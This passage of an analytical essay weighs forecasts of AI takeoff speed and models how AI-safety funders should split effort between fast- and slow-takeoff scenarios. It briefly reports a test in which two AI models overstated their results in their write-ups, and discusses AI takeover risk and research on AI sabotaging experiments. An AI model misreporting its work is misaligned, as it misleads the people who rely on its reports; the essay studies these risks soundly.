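Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, as Decrypt recounted in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited extra computing power and organisational investment. In an interview that The News International covered on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The October report deserves more weight than an interview remark because it is backed by data, though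 it may have missed the most recent changes. Companies may also differ in how much AI speeds up their research, in which case one company's speed-up is a poor guide to the whole field's.

### Whether AI can find new ideas

Toby Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that much depends on what kind of work AI progress requires. If researchers can get to very advanced AI by making small changes and keeping the ones that help, current models may be able to do most of the work, and growth could be explosive. If they need rare creative ideas, such as the idea of learning with neural networks, models have yet to show they can supply them.

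Epoch AI reported a direct test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could invent such a method.

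In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. One training method and two questions are a tiny sample of AI research, and models improved quickly during 2026. Still, agents in both tests were weak at judging which results are sound, and a company that removes people from its research needs its AI to do that. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR find that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, so clearer evidence may not arrive much before any fast takeoff.

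In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms, rather than larger training runs, accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Progress through algorithms favours a fast takeoff, since AI can improve algorithms far more quickly than anyone can build chip factories. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers use chips to find better algorithms. So the second case in the table, where scarce computing power turns acceleration into a slowdown, remains possible.

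### Forecasts of timelines and takeoff

Most of the numbers people quote in this debate are timelines. The table lists some of the best-known ones and the few figures on takeoff.

| Forecaster | Made or reported | Event | Figure | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 | Timeline |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything | Most likely 2026 or 2027 | Timeline |
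| AI Futures Project | 2025 | AI enters a self-improvement loop | 2 to 10 years | Timeline |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | Timeline |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | Median 2030, 80% range 2027 to after 2050 | Timeline |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% range 3 to 100 years | Timeline |
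| Commenter replying to Ord | 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 | Timeline |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | May 2026 | AI research with no human involvement | 60% by the end of 2028 | Timeline |
| Davidson and colleagues | 2026 | Automated software research to singularity | Within 6 years | Takeoff, simulated |
| Gan | 2026 | Automated coding to AI that beats top experts | 18 months | Takeoff, assumed |

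The events differ so much that the dates can't be compared directly. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that has doubled the rate of scientific progress. AI would probably reach that point after AI research was fully automated. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the researchers who gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Describing the same event differently can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

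Some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks. In his paper for Forethought, Ord observes that Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI soon, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for it to arrive but gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. Two people may hold the same view even if one stresses the early peak and the other the long tail. Even so, Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions, and that the field has too few past forecasts with known outcomes to tell whose judgement is best.

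Lermen (2026) reports Clark's estimate of 60%. Clark is a founder of a company that sells AI, and investors reward such confidence, but founders also see evidence that others don't. Lermen also cites a prediction by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, of an autonomous research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. OpenAI said it had achieved the first part on schedule, but it was judging its own work by its own standard.

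The evidence behind the takeoff figures is much weaker. The 18-month figure in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan uses it to study how a company should divide its chips and doesn't estimate how likely it is. The 18 months are also counted from the automation of coding, which comes before the automation of all AI research. Ord told Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but that such an explosion is credible. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed mostly agreed that agents would grow from assistants into autonomous AI developers, but disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

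### What planners could believe in 2025 and in 2026

By the end of 2025, planners had theories about a fast takeoff but almost no measurements to test them against. Thorstad's objection appeared in May 2024. In April 2025, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) posed the central question in their slides, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, which opened with a prediction that millions of automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into far less time. Interconnects and the AI Futures Project had published opposite answers. Nobody had published a reliable estimate of how much AI was speeding up research inside a leading company.

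On that evidence, a planner could reasonably have put the chance of a fast takeoff, given full automation, anywhere from about 10% to about 60%. These limits are a judgement. Going much below 10% required confidence that research gets harder faster than automated researchers improve, and the history of chips gave some reason to doubt that. Going much above 60% required assuming that computing power, coordination and generation time would all be minor obstacles, which nobody had shown.

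The chance that a fast takeoff would begin within about five years was lower, because full automation had to come first. A planner close to the survey's median might have given 10% to full automation by 2030, and one who trusted the companies more might have given 60%. Multiplying these figures by the chances of a fast takeoff after full automation gives a range of about 1% to 36%.

The evidence from 2026 has changed estimates of when AI research will be fully automated more than estimates of how fast takeoff would then be. OpenAI's task figures and METR's doubled pace make full automation within a few years much more believable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the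 risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR's failure to find a bottleneck is mild evidence for a fast takeoff, while Google DeepMind's steady index and the poor results on inventing methods are evidence against one. As of December 2026, a probability of about 15% to 70% for a fast takeoff, given full automation, seems reasonable.

Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI is a cautious low estimate for full automation of AI research within five years, because transformative AI is the later milestone. Someone as confident as Clark might put the chance of full automation at 70%. The chance of a fast takeoff beginning by the end of 2031 is then between 3% and about 50%. Most of the increase since 2025 is due to shorter timelines.

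## Dividing effort between possible worlds when returns diminish

For a funder who gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance, spending 30% of the budget preparing for one is best only if effort does equal good in both worlds, nobody else spends anything, and returns diminish at one particular rate. If any of these conditions fails, the best share can be far from 30%, even nothing or the whole budget.

### The allocation rule

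Imagine two possible worlds. In one, a fast takeoff begins within the funder's planning period. In the other it doesn't, either because takeoff is slow or because nobody has fully automated AI research by then. Four quantities describe each world:

- *p*, its probability
- *L*, its leverage, meaning how much good effort does there
- *e*, the effort that other people supply
- *x*, the effort that the funder adds

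The rule assumes that the good done in a world grows with the natural logarithm of total effort there, *e* + *x*. Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount of good, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. The funder chooses the *x* for each world to maximize the sum of *p* · *L* · ln(*e* + *x*) over both worlds, without exceeding the budget.

One more unit of effort in a world adds *p* · *L* / (*e* + *x*) to the sum. If that figure is 5 in the fast world and 3 in the slow one, the funder gains by moving a unit from slow to fast. Each move lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the funder should keep going until they are equal. At that point, total effort in each world is proportional to *p* · *L*:

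total effort in a world = (the budget + everyone else's effort) × (*p* · *L* for that world ÷ the sum of *p* · *L* over both worlds)

For each world, the funder subtracts what others already give from the amount the formula sets and supplies the rest. If others already give more than that amount to one world, the funder puts the whole budget into the other.

*L* compares the worlds at equal levels of total effort. The small number of people working on fast takeoff is no reason for a funder to raise it, because *e* already accounts for that. A funder who judges work on fast takeoff to be three times as valuable partly because it is neglected, and then uses both that 3 and the low *e* in the formula, counts neglectedness twice.

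Some large funders already reason this way about other causes. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy tried to equalise marginal returns, the good done by the last dollar in each area, across its work on global health and wellbeing. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, explained a large commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell in the same terms in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). If the last dollar did more good at one organisation than at the other, moving money between them would do more good without spending more. Both cases concern global health, where funders can use trials and death rates to estimate returns, whereas a funder of work against AI takeover has to rely on guesses.

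### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the fast world has a probability of 0.3 and a leverage of 3, and the slow world has a probability of 0.7 and a leverage of 1. The funder has 100 units of effort. Other people give 60 units to risks that matter in the slow world and none to risks that matter in the fast world.

The product *p* · *L* is 0.9 for the fast world and 0.7 for the slow world. Total effort is 160 units, so the fast world should get 0.9/1.6 of it, or 90 units. The slow world should get the other 70, of which others already supply 60. The funder's best split is therefore 90 units for the fast world and 10 for the slow world, even though the slow world is more than twice as likely.

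If leverage is equal in both worlds, the fast world should get only 30% of the 160 units, so the funder should give 48 to fast and 52 to slow. If leverage is 3 but nobody else is working on slow-world risks, the funder should give about 56 to fast and 44 to slow. In that case, giving 90 to fast and 10 to slow would be as bad as losing about a third of the money and dividing the rest optimally.

The best split also depends heavily on the probability of each world. The table shows the funder's best division of 100 units, with the fast world first and outside effort still at 60.

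| Probability of the fast world | Fast world has leverage 3 | Equal leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 and 95 | 2 and 98 |
| 10% | 40 and 60 | 16 and 84 |
| 20% | 69 and 31 | 32 and 68 |
| 30% | 90 and 10 | 48 and 52 |
| 36% | 100 and 0 | 58 and 42 |

A planner in 2025 could reasonably have put the chance of a fast takeoff within about five years anywhere from 1% to 36%, so the evidence was compatible with nearly every row. But to justify spending 90% of a budget on the fast world, the planner needed both a probability near the top of that range and high leverage there. With equal leverage, even a 36% chance supports only 58 units for the fast world. Forethought argues that efforts to reduce takeover risk probably have the most leverage if advanced AI arrives in two to ten years, but it is comparing timelines rather than takeoff speeds.

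Getting the probability wrong wastes some of the money, but not most of it. Suppose the funder splits the budget 90/10 with leverage at 3, and a better reading of the evidence would have put the chance at 10% instead of 30%. The mistake is equivalent to losing about 29 of the 100 units.

### Why people assume logarithmic returns

The logarithm comes from not knowing how hard a problem is. Someone buying laptops for schools can estimate the cost fairly well, but someone trying to make superhuman AI safe may not know the effort required to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled such a problem as one that is solved completely once effort reaches an unknown threshold, with nothing achieved before then.

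If we are very unsure where that level lies, we may think it as likely to fall between 20 and 40 units as between 200 and 400. Each doubling of effort then raises the chance of success by the same amount. If the lowest plausible difficulty is *a* and the highest is *b*, the chance of having solved the problem after *z* units is ln(*z*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*). When *a* is 10 and *b* is 1,000, each doubling adds about 15 percentage points. One more unit adds about 1.1 points when the total is 20, but only 0.11 when it is 200.

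This argument concerns a single problem. Cotton-Barratt made a similar one for a field with many problems. If their difficulties range smoothly over several orders of magnitude and their benefits don't depend on difficulty, researchers who solve the easiest problems first get roughly the same benefit from each doubling of total effort. He also simulated a field in which researchers can't tell which problems are easy, and so work on all of them equally. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of further effort by a factor of about 1.4, while logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. He suspected the gap came from the model, because real fields tend to open up new questions as they grow.

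Some evidence for logarithmic returns comes from outside AI. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) cites drug approvals and experience curves, which track how costs fall as an industry gains experience. But he also warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. Work on the safety of automated research was near its beginning in 2024, so the assumption is weakest for the field where supporters of concentration most need it.

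Researchers had applied this reasoning to AI safety long before the choices now in dispute. The Future of Life Institute published a proposal from the Global Priorities Project to model what extra AI safety effort would achieve, allowing for diminishing returns and uncertainty about the future. The scenarios would differ in when human-level AI arrived, what design produced it, and whether better systems would quickly replace the first ones. The last difference is close to the question of takeoff speed. The project planned to estimate each scenario's probability from existing forecasts, past attempts to prepare for coming challenges, and expert judgement.

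### If returns diminish faster or slower

Economists often use a more general curve, on which the value of one more unit of effort is inversely proportional to total effort raised to the power η (eta). The curve is logarithmic when η is 1, and returns diminish more slowly when η is smaller. If the last unit of effort is equally valuable in both worlds, total effort in each world is proportional to (*p* · *L*) raised to the power 1/η.

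If η is 0.5, the power is 2, so a world with twice the *p* · *L* should get four times the effort. If η is 2, it should get only about 1.4 times as much. As η approaches zero, an extra unit of effort does almost as much good as the first, and the funder should put nearly everything into the world with the higher *p* · *L*. The next table applies three values of η to the worked example, again with the fast world first.

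| Returns | Leverage 3, others give 60 to slow | Leverage 3, no outside effort | Equal leverage, others give 60 to slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminish slowly (η = 0.5) | 100 and 0 | 62 and 38 | 25 and 75 |
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 90 and 10 | 56 and 44 | 48 and 52 |
| Diminish quickly (η = 2) | 85 and 15 | 53 and 47 | 63 and 37 |

When returns diminish slowly, more of the total effort should go to whichever world has the higher *p* · *L*. That is the fast world with leverage at 3, but the slow world with equal leverage. Slowly diminishing returns alone therefore don't justify the focus on automated research.

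Returns may also diminish at different rates in the two worlds. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, illustrate this with two malaria charities. Each dollar of the first $10 million given to a charity that distributes bednets might do 1,100 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For the next $10 million, the multiple might fall only to 1,000, because the charity can buy more nets and move on to a place with slightly less malaria. For a charity that researches new treatments, the multiple might fall from 2,000 for the first $10 million to 500 for the second, because there are few suitable specialists left to hire.

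On those figures, a funder with $10 million should give it all to research, but one with $30 million should give $20 million of it to bednets. The same may be true of AI risks. Research into whether AI systems sabotage experiments depends on scarce specialists, as the malaria research does. Paying for hospital security upgrades is more like buying bednets, since a programme that works in a hundred hospitals can probably expand to a thousand. If so, small funders have better reason than large ones to concentrate on automated AI research, and a foundation whose budget doubles should put more than half of the new money into defences that can expand.

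### When a field needs a minimum size

On a logarithmic curve, the first units of effort are by far the most valuable. The formula even gives infinite value to the first unit in an empty field, which can't be right. But many projects achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. A team that checks the work of AI agents inside a company needs access to the company's systems, enough computing power and several engineers before it can check anything. A campaign for a new law may achieve nothing if it falls a few votes short.

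Suppose that two projects each need 60 units before they achieve anything, and a funder has 100. An even split would leave both projects short at 50 units each, so the funder does better to give one project at least 60. The threshold applies to the total from all sources, so two funders with 60 units each could both split their money evenly and still get both projects going. They would have to know each other's plans, though, because if one dropped out, the other's even split would achieve nothing.

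A minimum size can also reverse the usual advice to favor neglected problems. If a field needs 60 units of effort to achieve anything, ten more units have no effect in an empty field, but they are enough in a field that already has 50. In the worked example, the funder's 10 units for the slow world add to 60 from other people, so a threshold of 20 would do no harm. Without that outside effort, the funder's 10 units would fall below the threshold and be wasted.

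Thresholds are a reason for a funder with a small budget to concentrate it, but not a reason to choose one risk over another. In 2024, a defender of work on automated research and an advocate of a research centre on AI and wages could both have argued that their field needed a burst of money to reach a useful size.

### Effort that others will supply later

A funder should count both present effort and any future effort that will arrive in time to help. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), which had this as its central idea, compared preparing for human-level AI within 20 years with preparing for it 20 to 70 years away. Only people already alive and working could prepare for early AI, but many more could prepare for late AI. If returns diminish, an extra year of work is worth more in the early case because the total will be smaller.

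He built two models that each multiply a few ratios, which he asked colleagues to estimate. In the first, work today has no effect on how much other people do later. By the median estimates, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, and current work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI, since people can better foresee what will help soon. Late AI would also have 10 times as much total work done before it arrived. Multiplying the three figures gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as one on late AI.

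In the second model, work today attracts more work later, as when a researcher trains students who go on to train their own. A 1% boost to a field then stays a 1% boost however long the field keeps growing, so the work others will do later no longer counts against late AI. The comparison depends instead on how much work each problem had already received, and the median estimate was three times as much for late AI as for early AI. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on late AI comes out about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI.

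Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the models and tentatively concluded that early AI deserved more attention. The estimates behind the models varied widely. His colleagues' figures for how much more total work late AI would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30, and that range alone moves the first model's answer from about 0.5 to about 10. He also stressed that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the conclusions substantially.

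He was comparing timelines, but the same reasoning applies to takeoff. In a slow takeoff, governments, companies and universities would have years to respond to misuse and job losses after AI had begun to do its own research. In a fast one, most of the useful work would have to be done beforehand. Suppose that in the worked example other people will eventually add 100 units to slow-world risks, on top of the 60 they already give. With equal leverage, the funder's best split shifts from 48 on the fast world and 52 on the slow one to 78 and 22. With leverage at 3, the funder should spend everything on the fast world.

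This may be the best argument for concentration, since it can hold even if preparing for a fast takeoff has no special leverage. But it relies on effort nobody has yet promised. Even if governments build defences in 2032, those won't help patients in a hospital that criminals attack this year. The second model also provides an argument against concentration. If early work on structural risks persuades governments to act later, a funder who skips that work because they expect governments to act may remove the governments' reason for acting.

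Funders also have to decide how fast to spend. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving said it was accelerating its giving, mainly because it expected much more philanthropic money in future. Today's best opportunities do more good per dollar than those that will be left once money is plentiful, and grantees need time to hire before they can use large sums well. The foundation cautioned that much of the expected money depended on volatile assets and might never appear. Its argument concerned global health, but an AI safety funder who expects wealthy new donors has the same reason to spend early on the risks those donors will favour.

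Timing also matters inside an AI company. Gan models a company that, during a takeoff, divides a fixed amount of computing power among making its AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. The company can free up computing power for safety by serving customers less, or by doing less capability research, which delays the end of the takeoff. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better AI. When the finished AI would greatly improve services, the company does better to take the computing power only from serving customers.

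In the baseline version of Gan's model, the company should spend heavily on safety early in the takeoff. Using customers' computing power for this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how well safety research works, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats as the main unknown. A regulator who sets a maximum level of risk has to let the finishing date slip if safety research goes badly, while one who sets a date has to accept whatever risk remains.

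### One group's share and society's share

In the worked example, society's total effort is divided fairly evenly, with 90 units for the fast world and 70 for the slow one. The funder splits its own money nine to one in favor of the fast world because it is filling the gap that others left. So to show that a foundation chose badly by spending nearly everything on automated research, a critic would also have to show that society's total effort was badly divided.

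It is hard to work out how much others contribute. The world spends heavily on ordinary cybersecurity and public health, but only part of that effort helps against AI-assisted attacks. If only half of the 60 units in the example were relevant, the best split would change from 90 and 10 to 73 and 27. A funder who counted the whole security industry as work on AI misuse would put far too little effort into the slow world.

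It is also easy to undercount effort on the fast world. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that companies already have strong commercial reasons to make AI do what its developer intends. Governments and foundations that pay for the same work may add little, or replace what companies would have done. A company that wants AI to run its experiments has to make it follow instructions whether or not a foundation helps. It has weaker commercial reasons to fund research that might show its plans to be unsafe, so a foundation can expect to add more by funding that research.

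Low spending on a field can also be a warning, because if other funders are well informed and want the same things, they may have passed it over for its poor projects. Favaloro's difficulty in finding excellent technical projects suggests that this was partly true of AI safety. Neglectedness is a stronger reason to fund a field when something else explains it, such as most funders considering the risk far-fetched.

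A funder has less reason to concentrate on a neglected field as others begin to fund it. In the worked example, if others begin to give 60 units to the fast world, the funder's best split changes from 90 units for the fast world and 10 for the slow one to 64 and 36. If others give 90 units, the best split is nearly even. For every 10 units that others add to the fast world, the funder should move a little over four of its own to the slow one.

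Funding for AI safety as a whole has been growing quickly. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists giving by four funders that totals about $490 million in 2025 and an expected $1.7 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, expected to go from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes more money coming from people who have grown rich through AI, much of which Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation are expected to distribute. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar achieves less than a third as much when the field's funding is $1.7 billion as when it is $490 million. But if every part of AI safety grew at that rate, the best way to divide new money would hardly change. The case for concentrating on automated research weakens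 only to the extent that its funding grows faster than funding for misuse and structural risks, and the public figures don't break funding down by these areas.

Groups that plan without talking to one another can also overfund the same gap. Suppose two funders with 100 units each face the situation in the worked example, and each gives 90 units to the fast world and 10 to the other. The fast world gets 180 units when it should get about 146. The mistake costs them the equivalent of about 5% of their combined budget. If ten funders do the same, it costs about 22%. In 2024, a foundation could defend spending most of its money on a field because the field was nearly empty. To defend doing the same in 2026, it would need to know what the other funders were planning.

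## Whether effort counts for more if automation comes early

In the worked example, a funder's best contribution to the fast world rose from 48 units to 90 when that world was given three times the leverage of the slow one, a figure chosen only for illustration. People who have tried to estimate leverage have mostly compared early automation of AI research with late automation, rather than fast takeoff with slow. Their estimates are relevant to the funder's choice only if early automation tends to bring a fast takeoff.

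They also count neglectedness as part of leverage, so their figures need adjusting before use in the allocation formula, which already accounts for other people's effort.

### Why early work might count for more

If full automation comes at the end of 2027, few people outside AI safety will have had time to prepare for it. If it comes at the end of 2035, eight more years of recruits, donations and government programmes will have gone into the problem. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, which supplies many of the field's donors and researchers, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If AI safety work has always grown at such a rate and continues to, the total ever done will be 2.1 to 6 times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027. With logarithmic returns, an extra year of one researcher's time is then worth 2.1 to 6 times as much in the early case.

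Early automation is also easier to prepare for, because less will change before it arrives. Trevor Levin makes this point in *Timelines to what?*, an essay for Coefficient Giving's newsletter, and credits it to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. We probably know which companies and countries would build the most powerful AI by 2028, roughly what methods they would use, and which politicians would be in charge. We know much less about 2035. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord writes that by then a burst bubble may have ruined today's leading AI companies, export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and double-digit unemployment may have changed the politics of AI. Nine years before he wrote, nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

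AI takeover is probably more likely if automation comes early, so safety work has more risk to remove in that case. Suppose automation has a 25% chance of arriving within five years, and the chance of takeover is 30% if it does and 5% if it comes later. Early automation then contributes 7.5 percentage points of takeover risk and later automation 3.75, so the early scenario accounts for two-thirds of the total despite being less likely. Forethought mentions one reason early automation might not be riskier. Today's models gain a detailed understanding of human values from human writing, which may make them easier to train safely than whatever replaces them. But Forethought still thinks takeover is probably less likely if automation comes later.

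Existing contacts also matter more if automation comes early. Many AI safety researchers work at or with the companies now leading AI development, so those companies are more likely to adopt methods the researchers develop. Forethought expects this influence to shrink as the field becomes more crowded and governments take more control, and to shrink further if the leading projects move to China.

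Levin quantifies arguments like these. He starts from Greenblatt's rough view of when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI, which puts 15% of their importance before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. Levin multiplies the early share by three and the late share by one-third, then rescales all three shares to total 100%. This gives the early years 44% of the weight, the middle years 43% and the late years 13%.

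The result depends heavily on the multipliers. With milder ones of 1.5 and two-thirds, the early years would get 24%. Levin took his from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, and he warns that they may be totally wrong. Still, the answers suggest that more than a year before Forethought published its analysis, respondents at the field's largest funder thought effort was worth several times as much in early scenarios as in distant ones. Levin isn't sure that the field's actual effort is far from the split his numbers imply.

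### What a later date offers

Growth also favors the later scenario, because a person or foundation may have more to give by then. A funder whose investments grow as fast as the field could spend 2.1 to 6 times as much by 2035, but each dollar would achieve correspondingly less, so the two effects would roughly cancel. Researchers can't multiply their working hours like this, so neglectedness gives them a stronger reason to concentrate on early automation than it gives funders.

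But a graduate student who has little influence in 2027 may run a research group or a government office by 2035. Some projects also need many years because each step depends on the one before. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field Ord had never heard of, called AI governance. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

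Ord accepts that direct work on AI safety is more valuable now because it is neglected, and that in some cases this effect is larger than the value a long project loses from the risk of finishing too late. But a person's best option is often several times as good as their second best, so it can lose a good deal of value and still be the better choice. When the best option takes five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

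Later automation would also leave more time to understand the problem. Forethought points out that researchers have analysed some dangers in depth only in the last few years, including coups carried out with AI and the gradual loss of human influence over institutions. With another ten or twenty years, researchers might find much better ways to deal with them.

Effort would count for less in the early case if avoiding takeover were nearly impossible there. If the chance of avoiding takeover, *P*, rises with effort along an S-shaped logistic curve, one more unit of effort raises *P* by an amount proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). This amount is largest when *P* is 50% and small when *P* is near 0% or 100%. If *P* is 2% with early automation and 50% with late automation, a unit of effort raises *P* about 13 times as much in the late case. If *P* is 50% early and 95% late, it raises *P* about five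 times as much in the early case. High risk is therefore a reason to focus on early automation only for people who think success there is reasonably likely.

Pessimists can also try to delay automation. A commenter on Ord's paper argues that having less time makes researchers less likely to solve alignment, so work on buying time looks better by comparison.

### How much there is to save

Forethought's note of January 2026 adds a factor that most discussions of leverage leave out: how good the future would be if humanity did avoid takeover. Let *S* be the probability of avoiding takeover and *V* the value of the future if we avoid it. In the forum version of the note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, *V* runs from 0, the value of a future under AI takeover, to 1, the value of the best achievable future. The expected value of the future is *S* × *V*, and people can increase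 it in two ways:

- Work against takeover raises *S*. Its value is the increase in *S* multiplied by the default *V*.
- Work on the quality of the future, such as preventing coups, raises *V*. Its value is the increase in *V* multiplied by the default *S*.

If *V* is 0.25, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.0025 to the expected value of the future. If *V* is 0.5, the same cut adds twice as much. So the choice between focusing on early or late scenarios depends on how good a future each would lead to, as well as how much risk the work could remove.

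Two contributors to the note, Mia and Will, estimated *V* for automation by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They assumed nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible, and multiplied four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on humanity having avoided takeover and cleared the hurdles in the rows above it. The table shows Mia's estimate first and Will's second.

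| Probability or result | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power (fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything) | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, mainly war and bioweapons | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values having power | 57%, 16.0% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
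| **Value of the future without takeover** | **0.21, 0.044** | **0.27, 0.068** | **0.14, 0.043** |

Both expect the best future if automation comes by 2035. In the 2027 scenario, a rapid takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. In the 2045 scenario, China is more likely to lead, and both think extreme concentration of power is more likely under Chinese than American leadership.

Work against takeover is equally valuable in the 2027 and 2035 scenarios when the risk it removes, multiplied by *V*, is the same in both. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is therefore worth as much as lowering it in the 2027 scenario by about 1.29 points on Mia's estimates (0.27/0.21) or 1.54 points on Will's (0.068/0.044). Someone who could achieve that one-point reduction should prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could lower risk there by more than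 these amounts.

Mia's result for 2045 seems to contain an arithmetic error, since the four probabilities multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. With 0.16, the 2035 future is about 75% more valuable than the 2045 one, instead of 93%. The comparison between 2027 and 2035 doesn't change.

Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two probabilities, about values and moral reflection. Mia calls her estimates of both "illegible guesses", and Will is particularly unsure about the one on reflection. With only the first two probabilities, the 2035 future would be about 4% more valuable than the 2027 one by Mia's estimates and 6% by Will's. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding catastrophe and tyranny, and less about reaching a near-perfect future, would therefore have much less reason to prefer 2035.

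Forethought says its numbers are fragile. Mia and Will first expected later automation to lead to better futures, then changed their minds, largely because of China's growing influence in later scenarios. They warn that they could easily have put the highest value on the earliest scenario if they had used a slightly different model or done the exercise on another day. In that case, work on the 2027 scenario would be better even if it cut risk slightly less than work on later scenarios.

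The note also gives no numbers for the other half of the calculation, which is how much risk anyone could remove in each scenario. The growth figures suggest that a researcher might remove 2.1 to 6 times as much risk in the early scenario, well above the 1.3 to 1.5 times needed. But that estimate is based only on how much work others will have done. It assumes that the researcher is no more skilled in 2035, and that reducing risk isn't close to hopeless if automation comes early.

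### Which date to plan for

Forethought tentatively favours focusing on automation in 2027 for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately, and on a date closer to 2035 for funders. If automation came in 2027, the field would have more money than skilled people, and funders would struggle to find useful ways to spend tens of billions of dollars in time. Later automation might bring a slower takeoff, which could let funders use AI systems under human control as safety researchers, running as many copies as they could afford.

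This advice doesn't account for how likely each date is. If automation by the end of 2027 is half as likely as the 2035 scenario, early work has to cut risk by 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as later work would, instead of 1.3 to 1.5 times. There is also less time left to act on the advice. A researcher who followed it in January 2026 had almost two years before the end of 2027, but one who starts in December 2026 has about 13 months, most of which a newcomer could spend learning the field.

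Forethought tentatively recommends that people who work on the quality of the future focus on later scenarios, such as 2045. Humanity is more likely to avoid takeover in those scenarios, so improvements to the future are more likely to matter. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% with early automation and 90% with late automation, the same improvement would be worth 1.5 times as much in the late case. Forethought doesn't know whether such improvements would be easier or harder to make later. One person who replied to Ord's paper disagrees that this work has more leverage in later scenarios, but is very uncertain.

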